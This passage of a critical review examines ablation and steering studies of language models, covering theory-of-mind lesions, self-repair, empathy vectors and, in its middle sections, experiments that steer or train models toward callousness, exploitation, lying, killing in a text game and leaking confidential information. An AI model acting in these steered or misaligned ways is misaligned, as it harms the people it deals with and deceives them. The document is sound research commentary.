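Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs a certain operation when it starts, a fault in that operation will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The lesion result is correct, but it depends on which games the researchers chose, because a fourth game might need the same operation.

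The tasks were a large part of the problem. Starting a video game combines so many operations that when it fails, it is hard to tell which one broke. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. If losing a transistor stopped a program that only adds numbers but not one that only copies them, the transistor would probably belong to the circuit for addition. Researchers could then predict that losing it would also disrupt untested programs that add.

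The two researchers regard even successful localization as only a first step toward understanding, because knowing where the chip adds does not explain how it adds. Brains are even harder to study this way, because their tissue is difficult to damage cleanly and other regions can take over lost functions.

### Sparse damage and theory of mind

Language models are much larger than Plaut's network, and training rather than an engineer determines what their parts do. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for theory of mind. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, including the strengths of its connections. The researchers estimated how sensitive the model's errors on a set of belief stories were to each parameter *j*:

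$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2$$

Here *n* is the number of stories and *g*ᵢⱼ is how steeply the error on story *i* changes with parameter *j*. They selected the parameters with the highest values of *s*, left out any that also ranked highly for ordinary web text, and replaced each remaining one with the average of the other parameters in the same part of the model.

Wu and colleagues report that altering as little as 0.001% of the parameters substantially impaired theory of mind. Their initial selections ranged from 0.0002% to 0.005% of the parameters, before they excluded those important for ordinary text. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

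The test included false-belief stories. In one, James puts his keys in a drawer and goes out, and his wife moves them to a cabinet. The model has to complete a sentence about where he will look. In the control versions, James watches her move them, hears about it from her, or comes home to find them where he left them. His belief is true in these versions, so a model can answer correctly just by tracking where the keys are.

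The table gives averages calculated from the published scores for two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model and for all 14 models in which the method found sensitive parameters. The instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow users' requests.

| Model | False belief, before | False belief, after | True-belief controls, before | True-belief controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 26% | 63% | 57% |
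| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78% | 80% | 55% | 42% |
| Average of 14 models | 41% | 32% | 63% | 50% |

The first row looks like a selective loss of false-belief reasoning. In the second, the altered model did slightly better on false beliefs and worse on the controls. On average, the models lost about a fifth of their original score on both false beliefs and controls. If the damage had specifically impaired their ability to represent mistaken beliefs, their control scores should have fallen less.

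The models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most did worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. Their ability to predict ordinary text usually declined only a little.

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position encoding, which these models use to track word order. The altered parameters were concentrated where this encoding most strongly affects the model's activations. Changing them also disrupted attention, the process that determines which earlier words a model uses. Jamba, a model without rotary encoding, had no comparable weak point, and its average score rose from 62% to 63%.

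Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests in an announcement from Stevens Institute of Technology that models use these position-tracking patterns to form internal "beliefs". The results support a simpler explanation at least as well. A model that loses track of word order will have trouble with any story that depends on who did what first, whether or not the story is about beliefs.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tried about 25 selections of different sizes for each model and reported the one that lowered its theory-of-mind score the most, which exaggerates the typical damage. Random parameters are also a weak comparison, because changing so few of them rarely affects anything. A stricter comparison would use parameters selected in the same way for another task, such as arithmetic.

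### Looking for social-reasoning units

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, made a similar comparison using units instead of parameters. A unit is one position in the list of activations at a given layer. The researchers borrowed a brain-imaging method that compares activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story involve information that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about someone's mind.

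Researchers set to zero the 1% of units in each of 11 language models that responded most strongly to stories about beliefs relative to stories about photographs. This did not lower scores on three theory-of-mind tests significantly more than removing random units or the least responsive ones. Removing units that responded more to hard than to easy arithmetic harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the supposed theory-of-mind units.

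Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with a similar method. Jamaa and colleagues had used ten stories of each kind, whereas this team used GPT-5 to generate 1,400 items on false beliefs, irony and deceit, economic games and moral responsibility. They removed up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models. Scores fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). The researchers conclude that models use some of the same units for both.

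However, removing an equal number of units that barely distinguished the two kinds of story caused most of the same damage. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a model that originally scored 70% on theory of mind would drop to about 66% without these control units and to about 64.5% without the selected ones. Only the units selected using items about false beliefs and economic games clearly mattered more than the controls.

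Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear decline on two tests of general language ability, but they couldn't show that pragmatics declined more than general language did. Removing the units did impair entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are as a text describes changes to them. This ability is needed to understand both false-belief stories and descriptions of someone moving objects between boxes.

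Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), proposes a more specific explanation based on one model. Some attention heads in the model's middle layers detected when an earlier representation no longer matched the world. They contributed to the model's answers whether that representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

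If other models work this way, comparing belief stories with photograph stories will tend to miss the mechanism that solves both. The comparison removes whatever the two tasks share and leaves units that respond to other differences, such as how often the stories mention people. This could explain why Jamaa and colleagues found no special effect. Their result would then be weak evidence about whether the models have a localized mechanism for false-belief stories, because that mechanism might be localized without being specific to minds.

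### Compensation after ablation

Language models can also compensate for missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed the attention heads in one layer, a later layer appeared to take over their function. This compensation happens as the model processes the same text, without any retraining.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual attention heads in a small model, Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. The measure compares how much a head directly adds to the score of the next token with how much that score falls when the head is removed:

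$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct contribution} - \text{fall in score}$$

If a head adds 2 points to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5 points. This effect, called self-repair, partly made up for the removal of many heads in later layers, though the amount varied from one token to another.

When removing a part does not affect theory of mind, researchers can test for compensation by measuring the part's direct contribution before removing it, or by removing its likely backups at the same time. But also removing the backups makes general damage more likely, because more of the model is gone.

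### What a selective deficit can establish

A reliable selective deficit shows that two tasks depend on the removed part to different degrees. A double dissociation that recurs across many repetitions also rules out the possibility that the tasks differ only in their demand on a single shared resource. Both conclusions hold even when processing is distributed widely across the network, and they can rule out some theories of how the network works.

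A selective deficit after damage to one part of a network does not reveal what that part does. If we named parts after the tasks that fail when they are damaged, Plaut's network would have "concrete-word units" and the microprocessor would have a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", although those names don't describe what the parts do. It is easy to make the same mistake with a language model, and nobody has a circuit diagram to check the names against.

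Researchers can better identify what a part does by predicting which untried tasks will be impaired when it is damaged. If the parameters that Wu and colleagues altered mainly track word order, damaging them should impair copying a long passage that mentions no people, and it did. If the parameters were specific to theory of mind, the damaged models should still have been able to copy such passages and reason about outdated photographs.

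The experiments that looked for social-reasoning parts in language models tested perspective-taking, not considerate behavior. To separate the two, an ablation would have to make a model less willing to give something up for others without making it worse at false-belief stories, entity tracking or copying text. Showing the opposite deficit would take a second ablation that made the model worse at false-belief stories but no less willing to give things up. Even together, these results would show only that the two behaviors depend on the model's parts in different proportions, unless further tests revealed what those parts do.

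## Amplifying antisocial features in a language model

Researchers can study part of a network by strengthening it instead of removing it. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified three sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They reported that the model became callous and exploitative while its cognitive empathy stayed intact, and they compare this profile with the one often attributed to people with psychopathic traits. The model did not become more deceptive, so they suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways inside it.

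### Finding the features

Berg and Lulla wanted to find features linked to the Dark Triad, the personality traits of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy. They took 140 statements from questionnaires about these traits and had the model write two or three sentences about each statement twice, once as a manipulative person who exploits others without remorse and once as a kind and honest person. They then looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of comments. Among those more active in the manipulative comments, the top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

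This contrastive method has the same weakness as the subtraction used to compute a steering vector. It picks up any consistent difference between the two sets, including an exaggerated villainous tone. The method found nothing useful when the model answered only "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree". When the researchers repeated the search with 15 handwritten scenarios, "manipulation and control" came first again, but only two of the top five features were the same.

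For comparison, they searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and chose three other features, labelled "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

### Five instruments

Before each question, the model received an instruction that it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to answer with a single digit from 1 to 5. Berg and Lulla used five instruments:

- The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements about oneself.
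- The Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy has 36 statements about reading emotions, concern for others and enjoying others' suffering. Berg and Lulla scored the caring and callous statements about concern separately.
- The Behavioral Decision Task, which they wrote themselves, has 12 short scenarios about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity. Higher scores mean more antisocial choices.
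- Twenty moral dilemmas describe a harmful act. In ten of them the harm brings little benefit, and in the other ten it prevents something worse. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as accepting the harm.
- In six rounds of a deception game, the model tells another player which of two options is better. In three of the rounds, it would gain by lying.

The researchers ran each test five times per condition, with moderate randomness in the model's answers. They steered with the contrastive features at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4, and with the features chosen by label at 0.4. In a further condition, they told the model that it was a deeply Machiavellian person instead of steering it.

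| Measure | Strength −0.4 | No steering | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 | Label-chosen, 0.4 | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial choices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Dark Triad self-report | 2.51 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 3.31 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
| Callousness | 2.10 | 1.77 | 2.53 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Caring | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 4.42 |
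| Cognitive empathy | 4.42 | 3.92 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Accepts harm for little benefit | 40% | 20% | 18% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| Accepts harm for large benefit | 36% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 56% | 50% |

At a strength of 0.4, the average for antisocial choices rose to 2.15, still below the scale's midpoint of 3. Four of the 12 scenarios account for about three-quarters of the increase. In these, the model became more willing to report a colleague's error for personal advantage, let a useful misunderstanding stand, claim credit for a team's work, and retaliate for a public insult.

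### Large effect sizes from five similar trials

Berg and Lulla report the rise in antisocial choices as an effect size of *d* = 10.62. In research on people, an effect of 0.8 usually counts as large. The formula is

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average scores with and without steering, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the standard deviations across the five trials. The rise of 0.77 points, divided by a typical deviation of 0.073, gives about 10.6.

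The standard deviation used to calculate *d* reflects how much people differ from one another in a study of people, but here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it gets the same questions again. Those answers hardly vary, so almost any consistent change produces a very large *d*. Berg and Lulla describe cognitive empathy as intact, yet its fall from 3.92 to 3.50 gives a *d* of about 9.9.

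Raw points are more informative. Callousness rose by 1.96 points and cognitive empathy fell by 0.42, so steering changed the answers about callousness more. But cognitive empathy fell at every step as steering strength increased from −0.4 to 0.4. This makes it hard to call the ability unaffected, and even harder to support the paper's reference to "an enhanced understanding of others' emotions".

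Five repetitions also can't show whether the result would hold for other scenarios. The researchers would need many more scenarios, not more trials, to test that. They also chose the number of features and the strength by trying several combinations on the Short Dark Triad and the Behavioral Decision Task, two of the tests they then used to measure the effect.

### Combined features, reversed features and random ones

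Berg and Lulla also amplified each contrastive feature alone. Antisocial choices rose by 0.19 with "manipulation and control", 0.34 with "disregard for societal expectations" and 0.32 with "acting without consequences". These effects add up to 0.85, slightly more than the combined effect of 0.77. Berg and Lulla, however, report that the combined effect exceeds the sum, and they take this as a sign of synergy.

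The scores for some scenarios did change mainly when the three features were combined. The score for retaliating to an insult was 2.00 without steering and at most 2.40 with any single feature, but 3.40 with all three. This doesn't require the features to interact. If the model outputs a different digit only when the total push passes a threshold, three small pushes can change an answer that none of them changes alone.

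The features did differ in which answers they changed. "Acting without consequences" alone raised acceptance of harm for a large benefit to 50%, while "disregard for societal expectations" raised it only to 30%. This difference is better evidence for separable effects than the totals, but it comes from only ten dilemmas of each kind.

Reversing the features also increased the model's acceptance of harm, from 20% to 40% when the benefit was small and to 36% when it was large. Callousness and narcissism rose too, although Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell. If the features represented only antisocial tendencies, reversing them should have made the model more considerate. Since both amplifying and reversing them increased acceptance of harm, part of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from what the features represent.

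Berg and Lulla's own trials suggest that the disturbance could be substantial. When they amplified five features at a strength of 0.4, the model gave a valid answer to only three of the 12 scenarios. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) steered the same model to talk like a pirate while describing the Andromeda Galaxy. As they increased the strength, the model began to get facts wrong, and eventually every factual claim was false. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that suppressing three features together reduced a model's answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, while suppressing any one of them at the same strength did not.

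A control with random features or directions would help to separate the effects of a feature's meaning from the effects of disturbing the model, but Berg and Lulla did not include one. A LessWrong post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, shows why this matters. It reports steering another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a commenter repeated some of the tests with a random vector of the same magnitude. In a scenario where the model could leak confidential information, it did so 94% of the time when the commenter subtracted the random vector and 48% of the time when the commenter added it. The random vector hardly changed ratings of the model's personality, so random steering may affect some tests more than others.

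### Features chosen by label

Amplifying the features chosen by label raised the model's self-reported Dark Triad traits and callousness but did not make it choose antisocially more often in the 12 scenarios. Berg and Lulla conclude that features chosen by label change only how the model describes itself, while features found through contrast affect the mechanisms behind its behavior.

The results on the moral dilemmas contradict this. With the label-chosen features, the model accepted harm in 46% of the dilemmas with little benefit and 56% of those with a large benefit, about as often as with the contrastive features. Deciding whether to smother a baby to avoid capture doesn't require the model to describe itself, and neither does deciding whether to take credit for a colleague's work.

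The comparison also uses only one set of three features per method. The contrastive features have labels too, and a search for "manipulation" might well have found the first of them. One of the label-chosen features concerned threats, which are not a personality trait. If the researchers tuned the steering strength on the contrastive features, the label-chosen ones might have needed a different strength to change the scenario results.

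Other work better supports the general idea that a feature's label can mislead. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that match a concept in the text a model reads from features that push a concept into the text it writes. The features that match input text steer poorly, even when they look relevant. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified features labeled as passages in which an AI explains that it is an AI. This instead produced a contemplative voice in one model and sentences about "we" in another.

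However, the problem may be how researchers usually write labels rather than labels themselves. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features steered much better when their labels came from a different procedure. Choosing features by statistical contrast also has limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that simply taking the highest-scoring features does not give the most effective steering.

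### The evidence on deception

Berg and Lulla tested deception with the game and with two of the 12 scenarios, and neither showed any change. The game can't support their conclusion, because the model's answers did not depend on the payoffs. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of options A and B in one check, the model still recommended B. Whether its answers counted as lies therefore depended on which letter the researchers had given the better option. Even the Machiavellian prompt left the answers unchanged, though it pushed most other measures close to their limits.

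The two scenarios are more informative. In one, a colleague takes the blame for the model's mistake, and in the other, the seller of a car conceals a defect. Both scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, before and after steering. A model could become somewhat more willing to deceive and still choose 1 every time, so scores this low can hide a change. Most of the scenarios that changed a lot had started at 2.

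But the Machiavellian prompt did raise these scores. With that prompt, the average across the 12 scenarios was 4.83, and it could not have exceeded 4.33 if both deception scores had stayed at 1. So the null result shows that amplifying the three features at this strength was not enough to change the model's two answers about deception. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has made the model especially resistant to deceiving people, which is possible, but two questions are too few to establish a separate pathway for deception.

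### Questionnaire answers about reading emotions

The claim that the model kept its cognitive empathy is based on its responses to 12 statements. EMERGE, a collection of survey measures, lists them in full. They include "I can tell when someone is afraid" and a statement about seeing sadness in people's faces without being told. A model that receives only text can't see faces, so its agreement with the second statement isn't evidence of what it can perceive. The meta-analysis *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) found that even people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy barely predict their performance.

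Another problem is that eight of the 12 statements on cognitive empathy describe having the ability and four describe lacking it, so a model that agrees with everything gets a fairly high score. Agreeing with any of the six callous statements raises the callousness score. The table compares the steered model with a hypothetical one that answers 4 ("agree") to every statement.

| Scale | No steering | Steered at 0.4 | Answering 4 every time |
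|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.00 |

On three of the four scales, the steered model's scores are close to those expected if its answers didn't depend on the content of the statements. It tended to agree with both "I feel awful when I hurt someone's feelings" and "I don't worry much about hurting people's feelings", and with other statements like them. In the moral dilemmas, it gave exactly a 4 to every harmful act it accepted, however much good the act would do. A drift toward answering 4 could produce much of the reported contrast between callousness and cognitive empathy. It can't explain all the results, because the score for enjoying others' suffering stayed well below 4 and the deception scores stayed at 1. The researchers could check for this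 drift by reporting the answers to positively and negatively worded statements separately.

Other experiments suggest caution about questionnaires for language models. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) found that most of the seven models they tested scored lower on Dark Triad traits when the prompt implied that an employer or a court would evaluate the answers. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' questionnaire answers with the replies they were likely to give to ordinary users. Two personality questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly (an average correlation of 0.77), but the longer one agreed much less with the likely replies (0.26). When the researchers reworded questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

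In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested behavior more directly in 12 models, including the one Berg and Lulla used. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. Across all traits and tasks, only about 24% of the associations between self-report and behavior were significant, and just over half of those went in the direction expected from research on people.

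The Machiavellian prompt in Berg and Lulla's experiment produced the supposed profile more clearly than steering did, with callousness reaching 5.00 and cognitive empathy rising to 4.27. It instructed the model to imitate a kind of person rather than amplifying a chosen feature, and descriptions of manipulative people often portray them as good at reading others. A model can therefore give this pattern of answers whether or not it has separate parts for care and perspective-taking.

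A performance test would instead give the steered model false-belief stories, or conversations in which it has to work out which speaker is hurt. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) shows that such a test is practical. In that study, Chulo and Joshi gave a small model 1,000 stories about what characters believe, and steering raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, according to their abstract in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Berg and Lulla could give their model similar stories at each steering strength, along with tasks that involve no people, such as tracking objects. If accuracy stayed steady while antisocial choices increased, that would be evidence that steering spared perspective-taking. A drop in accuracy on both kinds of task would mean the model had become less capable overall.

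The scenarios would also need to improve. The model was told that the test was a personality questionnaire, and it rated what it would do in each scenario. These ratings are closer to self-reports than to behavior, because they had no consequences for the model or anyone else.

### Related experiments

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Berg and Lulla's experiment or a reply to it. The closest comparison is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which used further training instead of steering. The team trained seven models, again including Llama 3.3 70B, to give extreme answers to Dark Triad questionnaires. On the same self-report measure of empathy, models trained to be Machiavellian or psychopathic scored about the same as before on cognitive empathy but much higher on enjoyment of others' suffering.

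Deception increased, however. In three rounds of a similar game that rewarded lying, models trained on all three traits told an average of 1.44 lies, up from 1.03 before training. These averages combine seven models, so they don't show what happened in Llama alone. But they make it less likely that deception is generally separate from other antisocial behavior. The trained models were also worse at following instructions, so damage to other abilities is a concern here too.

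The Qwen experiment, which measured actions in a text adventure game rather than ratings, somewhat supports the idea that harm and deception can change separately. Steering made the model more likely to kill and cause physical harm, but less likely to deceive or manipulate. However, the researchers made their vector by contrasting prompts in which a script would grade the answer with prompts in which a person would, not by looking for an antisocial direction. The commenter found that the vector had almost no similarity to a direction contrasting ruthless with ethical instructions (0.02, where 1 would mean the same direction). Amplifying a direction can therefore make a model more harmful even if that direction mainly represents something else, such as who will read the answer.

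## Steering expressed empathy in language models

Berg and Lulla tried to make a model more callous. Other researchers have tried to make models more empathic, usually by steering their replies to people who are upset. A model that answers "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard" has expressed empathy, but it gives up nothing by doing so, and the reply may not help the person who reads it. Most of these experiments measure this kind of wording. They can show which internal directions make replies sound empathic, but not whether a model will do anything for the person it is talking to.

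### Separate vectors for concern, understanding and questions

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, tested whether a single direction controls empathic wording. They used EPITOME, a system for scoring replies to people who post about their problems online. Each reply gets 0, 1 or 2 points on three scales:

- Emotional reactions: does the reply express warmth or concern?
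- Interpretations: does it convey an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences?
- Explorations: does it ask about them?

The interpretations scale comes closest to perspective-taking, but a reply can earn 2 points just by paraphrasing the post.

For each scale, the researchers built a difference-of-means steering vector from the last-token activations of 100 replies that scored at least 1 and 100 that scored 0. They then used the vector to steer the model as it answered 200 posts. They tried this at every fourth layer of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B).

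An automated classifier trained on human ratings scored the replies. The researchers chose layer 15, where each vector raised its corresponding score in all three models at a steering strength of 1. GPT-5-mini also scored the replies for this layer. The table shows the changes in points.

| Vector added | Scored by | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Classifier | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
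| Emotional reactions | GPT-5-mini | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.23 |
| Explorations | Classifier | +0.57 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Explorations | GPT-5-mini | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Interpretations | Classifier | +0.32 | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Interpretations | GPT-5-mini | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.09 |

The classifier and GPT-5-mini gave very different scores for interpretations. On the same scale, the same unsteered Llama replies averaged 0.46 from the classifier and 1.88 from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's scores had little room to rise, but the size of the gap also makes it unclear what the classifier measures. In one example, someone wrote that they had enjoyed lying on the grass on the way home and recommended spending time in nature. Steered with the interpretations vector, Mistral replied that people often forget to take breaks and that nature is calming. The classifier's score rose from 0 to 2, although the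 reply shows almost no understanding of that person.

The vectors were also weaker than a plain instruction. Telling Llama to acknowledge the person's feelings warmly and compassionately raised its score for emotional reactions by 0.45 points, compared with 0.08 for the vector. This comparison is rough because the two tests formatted the posts differently.

### How far the three directions overlap

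If the three vectors controlled separate parts of the model, adding one should leave the other two scores alone. Ha and colleagues checked the geometry first, using the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. Emotional reactions and explorations were nearly perpendicular (0.08 to 0.13 across the three models). Emotional reactions and interpretations pointed partly in opposite directions (−0.25 to −0.32), and the opposition was stronger between explorations and interpretations (−0.45 to −0.53). With a cosine of −0.5, moving the activations one unit along one vector also moves them half a unit backward along the other.

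Steering one scale also changed the scores on others. When the researchers added the explorations vector to Llama, the score for explorations rose from 0.15 to 0.72, but the score for emotional reactions fell by 0.225. The two vectors are almost perpendicular, so their geometry doesn't predict this fall. Ha and colleagues suggest that the added questions displaced sympathetic phrases. If so, raising one score could lower the other because space in the reply is limited, regardless of how the model represents the two scales internally.

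Part of the overlap comes from the choice of examples. If people who ask questions in their replies tend to offer fewer interpretations, subtracting the averages will produce an explorations vector that also points away from interpretations. In a test on Llama, the researchers matched the high-scoring and low-scoring replies on the other two scales. The cosine between the explorations and interpretations vectors moved from −0.41 to −0.14, and the cosine between the emotional reactions and interpretations vectors from −0.40 to −0.12. The explorations vector also reduced the emotional reactions score by 0.05 points, compared with 0.12 without matching. Each vector still raised its own score about as much as it did without matching.

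In the one model and one sample where the researchers tested them, the matched vectors were closer to independent than those in the main results. Much of the apparent opposition may reflect how people write supportive replies on Reddit, where the examples came from, rather than how the model represents empathy.

### Why persona prompts mostly move something else

A model's replies also become more or less empathic when a prompt assigns it a persona. Llama's score for emotional reactions fell by 0.55 points when the prompt began "You are a cynical person" instead of "You are a person". Ha and colleagues asked whether such prompts work by moving the activations along the three empathy directions. For each persona, they calculated the average shift in activations **d** and the fraction of its squared length that lies within the space spanned by the three vectors:

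$$f = \frac{\|Q^{\top}\mathbf{d}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}$$

Here the columns of *Q* are three perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the three vectors. The average fraction was between 2.6% and 3.1%, depending on the model. If a persona shifts the activations by 10 units and the fraction is 3%, the part of the shift within that space is about 1.7 units long, since 1.7² is about 3% of 10².

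A 3% share of the shift is small but not negligible, since three random directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.07% on average if shifts were equally likely in every direction. More importantly, the 3% is a share of the whole shift, not just the part that affects empathy. An "engineer" persona may change a reply's vocabulary, tone and kind of advice as well as its warmth. The three directions could therefore carry all of the persona's effect on warmth and still account for only 3% of the shift.

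The cynical persona lowered the emotional reactions score by as much as 0.74 points in one model, yet no persona changed the cosine between the activations and the emotional reactions vector by more than 0.055. When the researchers steered Llama and Mistral with that vector, the score and the cosine changed together. Persona prompts therefore seem to change empathic wording largely through a different mechanism. However, the researchers averaged the persona activations over the whole reply but built the vectors from its last token, which could make the two look less related than they are. They could test the conclusion by removing the three directions while a persona prompt is in place and measuring how much of the prompt's effect on the scores remains.

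### Detecting empathy and controlling it

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for a direction that represents the willingness to set a task aside to meet someone's need. This definition of empathy is close to care, because helping can mean doing worse at the task. In one scenario, the model's goal is to collect coins, and it comes across someone being harassed.

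Two language models wrote 50 pairs of texts about such scenarios. One text in each pair put people's wellbeing first, and the other efficiency. Cadile used 35 pairs to find a direction in each of three other models and the remaining 15 to test it. Cadile measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen efficiency-focused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

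The table also compares Cadile's strongest steering push with the natural gap between the two kinds of text, both measured along the direction.

| Model | Detection (AUROC) | Steering success | Natural gap | Strongest push | Push relative to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (layer 16) | 1.00 | 65.3% | 12.3 | 20 | 1.6 times |
| Dolphin-Llama 3.1 8B (layer 12) | 0.996 | 94.4% | 1.0 | 10 | 10 times |
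| Phi-3-mini (layer 12) | 1.00 | 61.7% | 5.2 | 20 | 3.8 times |

The success rates are averages over several layers and scenarios, and Dolphin's covers only steering toward empathy. Detection was almost perfect in all three models, but steering failed more than a third of the time in Qwen and Phi-3. Even these two models' success rates may overstate how well steering worked. Cadile tried eight steering strengths on Qwen and ten on Phi-3, and the individual rates are all multiples of one-eighth and one-tenth respectively, so each strength probably counted as one success or failure. If success meant that empathy changed in the intended direction, chance alone would give about 50%. Both models scored exactly 50% in a scenario about suicide. The unsteered replies there were already empathic, which left little room for improvement, although Cadile interprets the scores as resistance to steering.

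Almost perfect detection was also easier to achieve than it sounds because there were so few test texts. In Phi-3, about one random direction in 20 reached an AUROC of 0.86 or more. The texts also differed in more than empathy, since the efficient ones contained more about the task. Cadile suggests that Phi-3's direction may measure a lack of focus on the task rather than empathy.

A test on new material supports this concern. People rated 12 replies written by Phi-3 for empathy. Their ratings correlated at 0.71 with scores along Phi-3's direction, but hardly at all with scores along Qwen's and Dolphin's (−0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this to each model representing empathy in its own coordinates. But the three models have activation lists of different lengths, so Cadile presumably used each direction to score activations from the same model, and differences in coordinates would not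 matter. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen and Dolphin directions picked up features of the original texts that didn't carry over to the new ones, although 12 replies are too few to be sure.

Successful steering is stronger evidence than detection, because a direction can separate two sets of texts perfectly without affecting what the model writes. But steering can fail by making the model incoherent, which is easy to misread as a loss of empathy. When Cadile steered Dolphin away from empathy, the model returned empty replies, fragments resembling code, or the word "move" over and over.

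Dolphin is a version of Llama whose developers removed its safety training, and Cadile suggests that such training may keep models coherent under steering. Another possible explanation is that Cadile pushed Dolphin harder than Qwen. The strongest push on Dolphin was about ten times the natural gap between the two kinds of text, compared with 1.6 times for Qwen. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolphin stayed coherent when pushed equally hard toward empathy.

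Even the successful cases mostly show a change in wording. When steered away from empathy, Qwen mentioned the harassment but wrote "my priority remains task completion". When steered toward empathy, it wrote that it would step in. These replies describe different choices, but the models wrote about the scenarios without playing them, so they gave up no coins to help.

### Whether anyone could measure the change

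*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) reports a more carefully controlled version of the steering test. Jisun used EPITOME replies to find one direction for emotional reactions and another for interpretations in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Both were easy to detect. Adding the emotional direction raised the classifier's score by 0.29 points in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. These gains are 26%, 8% and 4% of the difference in score between each model's ordinary replies to emotional and to neutral prompts.

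Pushes of equal size in random directions changed the text about as much as pushes in the interpretations direction, so a large change in the text doesn't by itself show that a direction represents empathy. But in Qwen and Llama, none of 12 random directions raised the emotional score as much as the emotional direction did.

Adding the interpretations direction had no measurable effect on the score for understanding. To test whether the classifier could have detected an effect, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies in which only one reply named what the person was specifically going through. The classifier did not reliably score that reply higher. The lack of a measured effect therefore can't show that the direction does nothing, and the same weakness casts doubt on the gains in interpretations that Ha and colleagues found with a similar classifier. Six volunteers picked the warmer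 of two replies in only 23 of 42 judgments, so their judgments couldn't show whether readers would notice the effect of steering either.

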